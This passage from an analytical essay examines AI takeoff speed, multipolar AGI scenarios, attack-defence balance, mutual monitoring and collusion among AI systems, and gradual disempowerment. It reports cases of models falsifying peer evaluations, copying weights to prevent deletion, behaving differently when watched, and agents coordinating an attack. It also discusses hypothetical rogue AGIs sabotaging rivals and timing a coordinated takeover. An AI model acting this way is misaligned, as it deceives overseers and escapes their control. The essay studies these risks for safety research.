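Some of the figures for how closely AI systems' errors correlate are less alarming than they look, because any competent forecasters err together when something surprising happens. If two people independently give an event a 20% chance and it occurs, both are wrong by 80 points. This applies to the correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

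The effect is clearer among copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that a market of ten was no more accurate than one copy working alone. The usual formula for this is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between errors. The copies had a correlation of about 0.68, so even a million of them would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters.

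Mixing models from different developers helps, but the benefit is limited because their errors overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate diversity and recommends estimating it from how the models behave.

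None of these studies measured the models' goals. Models can make the same mistakes without sharing a harmful goal, just as two doctors from the same medical school may misdiagnose the same disease without either wishing the patient harm. In the prediction-market experiment, some copies had instructions to bet against the truth, and their errors correlated negatively with those of the honest copies. So one model can behave in opposite ways when given opposing tasks, which supports Hubinger's critic. Shared mistakes matter mainly because they make AI systems worse at checking one another, whatever their goals.

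### What one bad system can do among its peers

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that the danger from a single misaligned AGI depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he writes that if attack is much easier, one such system could do immense damage or take over. If defence is easier, or the two are about equal, other AGIs can contain it and shut it down, provided enough of them are aligned. He compares rogue AIs to sociopaths and criminals, who make up a nontrivial share of the population without destroying mostly cooperative societies.

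The comparison with criminals is fair as long as the rogue AI remains a small part of the population. But an AI that steals enough computing power can make ten thousand copies of itself overnight, which no criminal can do, so defenders would have to protect data centres as well as the usual targets.

An early attack would most likely take place over computer networks. Millidge imagines an AGI that breaks into rival laboratories and deletes their models, or plants small errors in their code that ruin its competitors' training unnoticed. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity, especially when they have AI engineers of their own, though he suspects that a fully developed superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

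In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw a less hopeful conclusion from cybersecurity research, which is that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little and defenders may gain it as investment grows. If a network has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, the attack fails only if both found the same flaw, so it succeeds 99% of the time. If the defender finds and fixes 90 flaws and the attacker finds ten, the attack still succeeds 67% of the time. If the attacker still finds ten, the chance of success falls to 10% only when the defender has fixed 99.

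These numbers are based on the assumption that the two sides find flaws independently. Similar AI systems would tend to find the same flaws, which favours a defender who searches first, because the defender will already have fixed the flaws a similar attacker would have found. But similarity is a weakness against a different kind of attacker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that if closely related models write, defend and test the software, their failures coincide, so the tester is likely to miss the mistakes that the writer tends to make.

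Defenders also need time to deliver their repairs, and the experimental attacks on Firefox in November 2026 exploited that delay.

#### Attack time against lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put this timing into a simple model. The first AGI finishes its takeoff and prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second AGI starts later and prepares a defence that would permanently protect it. The first one wins if

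attack time < lag + defence time

The condition does not include the length of takeoff because takeoff lasts equally long for both systems. A slow takeoff therefore does not by itself protect the second system, although smaller capability gains may shorten the lag.

In one of their examples, if the units are read as days, the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. In another, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%. So what counts as a close race depends on how fast an attack can be. The median leading model since 2024 has stayed on top for about seven weeks. With a lag of seven weeks and a defence that takes one week, the second system survives only if the attack takes more than eight weeks. If the attack takes an afternoon, the second system doesn't survive even with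 a lag of two days.

The model's assumptions are hard on the follower, since a single attack decides everything and the follower has no protection until its own defence is ready. In later versions, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each AGI weigh whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving its rivals alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 0. The leader should then attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it has four rivals and an independent 80% chance of disabling each one, its chance of disabling all four is 41%, so it holds back. If failure does it less harm, so that a failed attack is still worth 50, the leader should attack whenever its chance of success is above 20%.

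Having more rivals makes an attempt at domination less attractive to an AGI, as long as failure would leave it worse off. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages an attempt, because an AGI that may be behind has more reason to build its defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume here that AGIs cannot make agreements they trust. If they can, knowing more about one another's strength might help them avoid a fight.

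### When a safe first system cannot stop an unsafe second one

Even if nobody attacks the leading system, it may be unable to protect anyone else. Asya Bergal, writing for AI Impacts, calls this a vulnerable world. In one case she describes, a very large number of people can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. In a related case, somebody builds a safe AGI first, but defence is too weak for it to prevent harm from the unsafe ones that soon follow.

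She reasoned from the state of machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the progress but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the leaders could protect their software from well-funded thieves, and thought they had strong reasons to stay open because secrecy makes recruiting harder.

The leading companies have since become much more secretive, but open-weight models mean her scenario is still possible. If their lag behind the leading models stays at its 2026 level, a developer that built a safe system first would have roughly four to seven months to strengthen the world's defences before anyone with enough chips could download a comparable model and remove its safeguards.

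Under the at-least-one formula, a small risk per group becomes a large total risk when many groups can build AGI. If 200 groups can each build an AGI, and each has a 1% chance of building a dangerous one, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Cutting each group's risk to 0.1% still leaves an 18% chance. Alignment research that brings the leading company's risk close to zero hardly changes these totals if the other 199 groups ignore it.

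A safe system could have a large lead and still be unable to use it. Its developers presumably do not want it to break into every rival's computers, and the law forbids that, but neither limit would restrain a misaligned system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention a possible alignment tax, a loss of capability from the extra constraints on an aligned system.

A law-abiding system can provide some defences, such as finding software flaws and helping the software's owners fix them. Millidge adds that defenders can work openly, while someone building a biological weapon has to do it in secret. But a vaccine has to reach billions of people, and an attacker needs only one release to succeed. I expect good AI to close the gap in cybersecurity sooner than in biology.

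### One aligned AGI in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless prefer a world with several superintelligences to a world with one. In their example, each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They argue that people might survive with that much support, just as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

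They call this judgment tentative, and it depends on having many independent systems. With only five, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 59% chance that none is aligned and less than a 1% chance that most are. If all the systems share the same training methods, and so the same flaws, either all are aligned or none is, and the chance that all are aligned is only 10%. Small states also have trade, territory or votes that larger states want, while it is less clear what people could offer a coalition of superintelligences.

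The preference can also reverse when alignment usually works, depending on the balance of attack and defence. Suppose that each AGI has a 90% chance of being aligned. A single dominant AGI then gives people a 90% chance of a good outcome. With five independent AGIs, the chance that all are aligned is only 59%, but the chance that a majority are is 99%. Five are therefore worse than one if a single misaligned system can ruin everything, but better if an aligned majority can contain the rest.

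Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own main reservation is that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AGIs, even if many of the AGIs meant them well. For example, if people had a 10% chance of surviving under one AGI, a 30% chance with several AGIs at peace, and no chance if those AGIs went to war, then having several would be safer only if the chance of war were below two-thirds.

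They also do not recommend more AGI projects. More projects would shorten the lag between systems, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems at all, and to detect and disable the dangerous ones. They have more confidence in measures such as automated repair of software flaws, which would help against a misaligned AGI regardless of how many others existed.

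### Mutual checking and collusion

People who hope that several advanced systems will restrain one another usually have mutual monitoring in mind as well as open conflict. Rival companies' AI systems could inspect one another's code, watch for intrusions and report suspicious behaviour to people. A misaligned system would then have to deceive monitors that its own developer did not build. Even a misaligned rival might have reason to expose it, because a takeover by one system would defeat the aims of the others.

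The at-least-one formula usually counts against people, but here it helps them, because a plot is more likely to be exposed when more systems join it. If ten systems join a plot and each has an independent 5% chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one does so is 40%.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to have AIs check one another to fail. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* with a story about a few children who govern a city of warring sociopaths. The children reward anyone who informs on a plot, which works until the sociopaths realise they can seize the rewards for themselves. They argue that using such systems to solve alignment would be harder still, because success would permanently end the misaligned systems' chance of taking control.

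They also argue that a monitor must be clever enough to recognise the tricks of the system it watches, but that a monitor that clever might itself betray people. They add that today's models can already pass one another hidden messages, even when developers trained them separately.

In the story, every adult in the city is a sociopath. A few honest adults would make plotting much riskier, so the objection weakens as the systems become more independent and share fewer flaws. The dilemma is also less severe for close competitors, because a monitor that has plenty of time and can read another system's reasoning does not have to be cleverer than that system.

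The two sides make opposite assumptions about whether AIs can trust one another's promises. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that they can, because a leader that has won concessions from a weaker rival can still gain by attacking it later. The same doubt applies to AIs that conspire, since they would have to trust one another to divide the gains. Binding agreements would let AIs avoid wars that would harm people, but would also let them collude to exclude people. Without such agreements, collusion is fragile and war is more likely. Nobody has shown why AIs would be able to keep the peace but unable to conspire.

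#### Waiting for the same moment

Misaligned systems might not need an agreement to act at the same time. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which thousands of superhuman systems around the world wait for the day when they calculate that a change of strategy would succeed. Similar systems with similar information could each arrive at the same day independently.

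A misaligned system that waits to act normally risks being replaced by a successor with different aims. In a homogeneous takeoff, though, the successor would probably have much the same aims, so the system could let itself be replaced and lose little. Hubinger concludes that the first visible sign of deception might be a coordinated move too large to reverse. His critic replied that people could still catch incompetent deception, or demonstrate it in the laboratory, before any such move. The 2026 incidents so far support the critic's view.

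Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not depend on there being only one advanced AI. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say they chose one partly because a story about rival factions of AIs would be harder to write and full of distracting detail. They also think a single AI is more realistic, since AlphaGo and ChatGPT each had almost no peers when they came out. But they find it hard to predict whether one system will dominate, and they think it makes little difference to people whether one AI or a group carries out the plan.

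Whether one system or several carry out the plan makes little difference once it has succeeded, but it does affect how likely the plan is to succeed. A single misaligned system can act alone, whereas a group needs enough misaligned members and no member that reports the plan. ChatGPT is also a doubtful precedent, because its rivals caught up and its head start did not make OpenAI dominant. Sacks's observation about close competitors therefore weakens the book's argument somewhat, and how much depends on how alike the competitors' systems are.

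### How groups of agents have behaved so far

The evidence from 2026 suggests that advanced systems may not check one another reliably. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, in which models had to assess other models. Some falsified the scores or copied the other model's weights to a different server to save it from deletion. In some cases, a model pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and cheated when it thought they were not. Song told Fortune that the instructions had not mentioned protecting other models.

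The attack on Hugging Face showed how quickly agents can organise. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents were in separate restricted environments, yet more than 50 were posting on the message board within a few hours of the first message. Some deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the others. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Near-identical systems therefore cooperated easily, as Hubinger had expected. But they had similar tasks and no reason to compete, so the attack is weaker evidence of how agents working for rival companies would treat one another.

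A few agents held back. Commenters on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, pointed to one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed away. The reasoning they quote does not mention telling anyone. Another agent vetoed a plan to trick people into giving the group access, although it had designed the upload used in the attack. Refusals like these limit the size of a plot, but people learn of the plot only if an agent reports it.

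How much damage a group can do also depends on the powers its members hold. *Colosseum* (2026) tests collusion among AI agents that are supposed to cooperate on a shared task. Coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources reliably got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary department agents could fail because they had few available actions. Even without solving alignment, developers can apply this result by making sure that no agent controls a resource that all the others depend on.

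The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced the problem of similar monitors. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts because there were too many for people to read. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a misleading description. When asked to review the episode, a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no specific evidence that either agent had done this on purpose. Some commenters asked why they had not used another company's model. That would have been a sensible precaution, but the studies of shared errors suggest that it would have removed only part of the bias.

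## How control could be lost without a jump or a dominant system

A plot among AI systems can fail if somebody notices it. People might also lose control gradually, without any plot, while most AI systems do the jobs their owners gave them. Several researchers have argued that this could end in catastrophe even if every capability gain is small and no company or country ever dominates.

### Getting what people can measure

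Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals they can't. Someone can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether Alice would make society better. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources.

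Machine learning works by trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help far more with the measurable goals. Companies and governments will tell AI systems to raise profits or reduce complaints, because those figures roughly track what they want. That stops being true once the systems find ways to improve the figures without helping anyone. A police force's AI might reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining. Investors might own increasingly valuable shares and spend the profits on good causes, while their advisers mislead them about whether the money achieves anything.

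A toy calculation shows how small a capability gain could cause this. Suppose an AI can spend each hour either improving a service or manipulating the customers who rate it. An hour of improvement adds 10 points to the rating and an hour of manipulation adds 9, so the AI works on the service. Its successor is slightly better at manipulation and can add 11 points an hour, so it manipulates customers instead. The rating now rises 10% faster, but the service stops improving. With diminishing returns, the successor would move only some of its time to manipulation, but managers who watched the rating would still see it rise.

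Christiano thinks people will at first notice such problems and fix them with better measures and bans on manipulation. As the economy gets more complicated, they will need AI to find the flaws and will have to train that AI on something measurable too. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really will be getting richer, and informed observers will disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the problems will look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that people have lost control.

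This argument still requires misaligned systems, since they optimize a metric instead of what people wanted it to measure. Competition makes this misalignment harder to correct.

### Many systems failing at once

Christiano also worries that training will produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to score well, because developers then deploy it. He is unsure how often this would happen. Developers change their systems gradually, so they might instil roughly the right aims before any system is sophisticated enough to use good scores to gain influence. But if those aims are still imperfect by then, training could strengthen the desire for influence as easily as it corrects them.

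At first, such systems would do useful work, running businesses or giving sensible policy advice. Now and then one would fail badly, for example an automated company that took its investors' money and disappeared. Christiano points out that people who promptly stop every small failure may never see a medium-sized one, which might be needed to persuade governments to pay for expensive precautions.

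The danger grows as society becomes too dependent on automation to recover from many systems failing at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then cause the first failures, which would worsen the crisis and expose other systems to conditions their training never covered. Some would fail because they couldn't handle those conditions. Others would stop cooperating because gaining influence in the aftermath would serve their goals better than obeying institutions that could no longer reward or punish them. Control could also be lost quietly, if generals gave an order and their automated army ignored it.

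Losing control this way requires many misaligned systems in important positions, but they could all be copies of one company's model. Small capability gains contribute by giving society time to install AI everywhere before any system can take over. If takeoff is fast enough, Christiano expects much the same problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory. He thinks fast progress makes these problems worse, but several years of warning would not reassure him.

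### Companies that cannot afford to slow down

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which competition causes most of the harm. Technology companies sell AI assistants that become good enough to replace managers, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, until together they can make everything they need without outside suppliers. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. Even the firms' boards cannot tell whether the firms still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, their factories are well defended and people depend on them. The factories then use up farmland, water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

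Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports from the automated firms, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules. Every version ends the same way. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In his story, aligning or shutting down one company would achieve little, because a competitor would take over its customers.

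Christiano did not see why the owners would lose out. A company whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could fully automate, compete as hard as any other company and still pay out its profits. Its AI chief executive could also warn the board about where things were heading.

Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI chief executive to stop asking. At first the two would meet regularly, but the meetings would slow the company down, so the board would cut them back despite the AI's warnings. Every board would wish the others would stop cutting back, but none would be able to stop alone. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so a company can serve its owners slightly less well each year without any system betraying them. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

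They partly disagree about a word, but they also disagree about how much it costs to keep companies working for people. Christiano illustrated his view with savings. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that its owner reinvests, then

fraction of original share kept = *G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

where *G* is the number of times the economy multiplies, *s* is the fraction this owner reinvests and *S* is the average fraction. Suppose the economy grows 10,000-fold, the average owner reinvests 99% and one owner reinvests 95%. Christiano estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half, but by this formula it falls by only about a third. So spending a little on human needs costs little influence, even over a very long time. An owner who spends half of all income keeps only about 1% of the original share, though by then this owner is about 100 times richer than at the start.

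Critch agrees that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He expects the main burden to come from coordination early on, when a company or country that cares less about human values can move faster than its rivals. Each advantage might be too small to make governments act, but together they could decide who wins. Nobody has measured this burden. The code-review bottleneck at Anthropic suggests that companies do face pressure to check less, but they might also relieve it by finding faster ways to check.

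In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through such a race between two or more cultures. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single dominant power.

### Why institutions listen to people

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues explained this kind of danger more generally and called it gradual disempowerment. They argued that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. If AI replaces both, that reason disappears, even if nobody changes a law.

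Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how this process is expected to work in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over business decisions, so people lose both their wages and their bargaining power. In culture, large amounts of AI-generated material change which ideas spread, and some of it may succeed by exploiting human weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy that has no real place for democratic participation.

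When people lose control in one area, they can lose it faster in others. Automated companies have more money for lobbying, a government that depends on their taxes has reason to protect them, and the media they fund can make the arrangement seem normal.

#### A state that no longer needs its workers

A hypothetical country taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. Automation triples its output, but wages' share of output falls from 60% to 5%.

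| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 57 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 61.5 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

Suppose the government pays 40 of its revenue to the people who used to live on wages. Their income after tax rises from 42 to 50.5, so they are a fifth better off and may well vote for the arrangement. But they have lost most of their power to punish the government. A general strike would once have cost it most of its revenue but would now cost it less than a tenth. If the government halved the payments, it would save 20 and lose hardly any tax, while the former workers would be much poorer than before automation.

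Elections and courts might still prevent this. Human soldiers and officials might too, because they can refuse orders, but a government that automates its army and offices no longer needs their consent. All of this could happen with every machine obeying its owner and without competition from other countries. Such competition would add to the pressure, because a rival that spent the money on chips instead of citizens might grow faster.

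Countries that live on oil revenue are the nearest real comparison to a fully automated state. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can get a lot of its money from something other than wages and still serve its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to work, staff the state and defend the country. Full automation would be a much harder test of good institutions, because the state would no longer need its people for these things.

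### Which steps need misaligned systems

The arguments are easier to assess when broken into steps, because the steps require different things.

| Step | Needs misaligned AI? | Needs competition? | Needs many actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured goals replace real ones (Christiano) | Yes | No, but it makes correction costly | No |
| Automated systems fail together (Christiano) | Yes | No, but it speeds up automation | No, only many systems |
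| Boards give up checking their AI (Critch) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies stop serving even their owners (Critch) | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| The state stops needing its workers (Kulveit) | No | No, but it speeds up automation | No |
| Nobody, including the rulers, can steer (Kulveit) | Disputed | Probably | Probably |

The steps that clearly work without misaligned AI take power from most people and leave it with owners and officials. The steps in which owners and officials lose it too are disputed. A critic of Kulveit and colleagues similarly argued that their evidence supports a dangerous concentration of power better than the disempowerment of everyone. He asked for a single story, plausible at each step, in which power ends up with AI systems rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

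One of Kulveit's co-authors conceded that the paper did not spell out how gradual disempowerment relates to AI takeover. He was interested in it partly because he thought it would make a takeover more likely, much as racing does. This link to takeover seems to be the most convincing version of the argument. If an AI turns out to be misaligned, a government that has handed it its army and offices is in much more danger than one that has not, even if the AI behaved well when it was first given the work.

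### Ownership, votes and honest advice

The simplest reply to all these arguments is that people will still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders understand little of what their companies do, but the companies still mostly make money for them. As long as the law enforces ownership, the owners can vote to change course if they expect to lose everything. Each can refuse to give up power, so they don't have to cooperate for the good of humanity.

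Kulveit answered that powerful people have less control than this reply assumes. Chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their time serving the needs of the organisations they lead, and those who don't tend to lose their jobs. He also doubted that developers align today's AI systems with individual people. If companies and ministries align AI with their own institutional goals, the AI will make them more effective at what they already do, and that may serve people less well than it appears to.

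Another participant illustrated the problem with two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same goal but requires that the team's people stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives, Team A wins, and its people may no longer be in control. This follows only because the example assumes that a slightly weaker team is eliminated within a week. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each spent long periods behind a rival without going out of business. Unless competition becomes much harsher than that, people can accept being somewhat less powerful in order to stay in control.

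#### What aligned advisers could do

Critics put most weight on the reply that people can ask AI systems where a policy will lead. If the systems honestly try to help their users, they will say so when it leads to disempowerment. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that such advisers would warn the American and Chinese governments, which already regulate companies and fight wars over much smaller dangers. Only a handful of powers would have to agree, and they could give up a lot and still stay ahead of everyone else. He thought reasonably good alignment would remove well over half of the risk.

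Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. His reply is therefore stronger when the close competitors are a few large companies under two governments than when there are hundreds of groups around the world. The spread of open-weight models weakens his reply, though the scarcity of chips still helps the large powers.

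Advice can also fail when the adviser is honest but wrong. One commenter imagined governments handing military decisions to AI systems that have done well at other tasks but are bad at bargaining with rivals. The systems recommend automatic retaliation, the leaders agree, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to stop it. The reply was that an AI powerful enough to be given that role should be able to forecast the danger. That is likely but not certain, because leaders often assume that someone who excels at one task will be good at another.

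People may also have conflicting wishes. Someone who asks an AI to protect their long-term interests may not want it to question their beliefs or upset their daily life. An obedient system could respect the second wish and leave them worse off. It could instead try to make them wiser, but then it would be steering them, and critics of the gradual disempowerment argument say an aligned AI would prevent such steering.

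Corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve only part of the problem, although a commenter under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* thought it would be enough. It would help a lot in the later stages, when the alternative is an army that ignores orders, but it would not help workers whose government has a corrigible army, because the government would give the corrections.

Weaker alignment might not be enough for the advisers either. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formalizes Kulveit's main loop with an AI that only gives advice, but whose advice affects how much influence it has later. This means people cannot make an adviser safe just by denying it the ability to act. The model does not refute critics who assume an aligned adviser, because its adviser pursues something other than its user's power.

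### Whether people would push back

Jedlička's main objection to gradual disempowerment is that the people in these scenarios hardly do anything. He examines Kulveit's account and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Both accounts include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. People have responded to past technological change by forming movements, passing laws and fighting over who benefits. He expects AI to provoke the same kind of conflict, which could divert or reverse the trends these scenarios project.

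The American polls and ballot measures of 2026 support his view, because the public became alarmed before AI had replaced most people's jobs. A scenario in which the public doesn't react until it is too late therefore looks less plausible.

But resistance does not always restore control. Christiano predicted populist campaigns for reform but expected most of them to be badly aimed. A town that blocks a data centre gains no influence over the AI that its bank or government uses. Jedlička also describes a "social singularity", an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. If he is right, politics could change suddenly even if AI improves gradually.

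### Whether the early steps are visible

A slow process gives people time to correct it, but they can use that time only if they recognise what is happening and still have the means to change it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. On this definition, a company that lets AI make nearly all its decisions has not permanently disempowered its managers if they can still change its goals and take the work back.

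But those abilities can fade without any official change. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments treat human judgement as a slow and expensive step. Each time they skip it, people get less practice, so their judgement gets worse and skipping it looks more sensible the next time. Citizens can still vote at the end, but nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions. The mechanism is plausible, since people do lose skills they stop using, but the scenario is imagined and the paper does not measure how fast this happens.

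Armies have particular reason to worry about losing control gradually. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control could shrink in steps too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that researchers could track control over long periods to catch the decline early. Kulveit and colleagues also wanted ways to distinguish AI that assists people from AI that displaces their influence, and to find the point beyond which the damage becomes critical. Without such a point, it would be hard to tell whether a general who accepts an AI's recommendation 95% of the time is using a good tool or has stopped commanding.

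Some researchers look for early signs in how people already use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies what it calls situational disempowerment, which includes cases where a person acts against their own values or acts, even sincerely, on a badly distorted view of reality. The study connects these conversations to Kulveit's scenario through the workplace, where people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want even while a person still signs off on everything.

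This makes it unreliable to judge human control by how many decisions people approve or how many jobs they still hold. A better test would be whether an organisation can still overrule its AI and keep operating. A tax office, for example, could have its staff decide a random sample of cases without the AI each year, then compare the results with the AI's and investigate the differences. If the staff could no longer do the work, the office would find out while it could still train them.

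## How the assumptions change what to work on and when

Nobody has the staff or money to work on all these dangers at once. People who want to reduce the risk have to choose which ones to work on, and whether to do the work now or wait until the systems and their faults are easier to study. Both choices depend on how large they expect capability gains to be and how many developers they expect to keep up with one another.

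### Why researchers might prepare for the takeoff they least want

In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence its speed, but that technical safety research today should mostly assume a fast one.

Both recommendations depend on a guess about how much safety work other people will do. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps as widely as concern about climate change has, and safety work might grow to hundreds of times what people had done before. That makes a slow takeoff safer, but it also means one researcher working today adds very little to the total. In a fast takeoff, today's research may be nearly all there is.

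How much this matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose nobody knows how hard alignment is, so that it is as likely to need between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. Each tenfold increase in total work then raises the chance of success by the same amount, and one extra unit of work is worth an amount proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the total. Take a 20% chance of a fast takeoff with a total of 1 and an 80% chance of a slow takeoff with a total of 100. A unit of work today is then worth

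fast takeoff: 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2

slow takeoff: 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.008

On these estimates, research aimed at a fast takeoff has 25 times the expected value of research aimed at a slow one, although a slow takeoff is four times as likely. The two kinds of research would be about equal in expected value if the chance of a fast takeoff were only 1%. Research that helps in both cases has an expected value equal to the sum of the two.

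Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against applying this focus to broader strategy, because strategic choices can change how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, so anyone who assumed a fast takeoff would want developers to avoid it. But it might also be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

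As an example with invented numbers, suppose a transparent design has a 30% chance of leading to a fast takeoff, and the risk of catastrophe is 50% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. The overall risk is 22%. An opaque design raises the two risks of catastrophe to 70% and 12% but cuts the chance of a fast takeoff to 10%. Its overall risk is about 18%, so it is the safer choice even though it is more dangerous at either speed.

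### What shrinks the 25-to-1 ratio

The ratio depends heavily on the assumption that safety work grows a hundredfold. If the work grows only tenfold, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1. If the chance of a fast takeoff is also only 5%, research aimed at a slow takeoff becomes almost twice as valuable as research aimed at a fast one.

The staff moves of 2026 fell far short of a hundredfold increase. Anthropic's plan to shift more than 100 further people to safety-related work was large for the field, but only AI agents could plausibly multiply the work by 100 within a few years. So far, those agents have done best on faults that people had already described and measured. The leverage argument therefore applies most strongly to problems that nobody has yet turned into a benchmark. Shlegeris similarly advised people to look for work that industry would neglect.

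Early work is also worth more if later researchers build on it. Suppose safety research would total 1,000 researcher-years in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slow one. Ten extra researcher-years now might produce a method or dataset that saves the later researchers 0.25% of their time, which is a small saving for a good tool that everybody uses. In the slow case, that would save 250 researcher-years, enough to make the early work as valuable as it is in the fast case.

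Some research takes years however many people work on it, because each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a problem needs eight years of such work and a four-year takeoff starts five years from now. Researchers who begin today will finish a year before takeoff ends. Those who begin when takeoff starts will be only halfway through when it ends. If takeoff lasts a month instead, neither group will finish in time. For this problem, the reason to start today is that takeoff may be slow, contrary to the usual advice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that doing research in sequence has some advantages, but expect the quantity of later work to outweigh them.

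The argument also holds only if there is some hope of success in a fast takeoff. If alignment certainly requires 10,000 researcher-years, adding ten researcher-years to the 1,000 available achieves nothing. When a reader of the post asked whether the argument depends on how difficult alignment is, the reply was that the adjustment should be modest, because no existing argument about the difficulty seems very robust. With the original numbers, the fast case remains the priority unless an extra unit of work there has less than 4% of the effect assumed above. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might think the effect is that small, and would then have more reason to try to stop AI development than to do more research.

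### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson agrees that the possibility of a sudden leap would justify early work. In AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagined that AGI might arrive all at once, with the same chance each year and an average wait of two centuries. It would then have a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which he thought high enough that people should do something. But if progress consists of many small steps, the arrival date varies much less, perhaps by 10% either way, and hardly anyone needs to prepare 200 years ahead.

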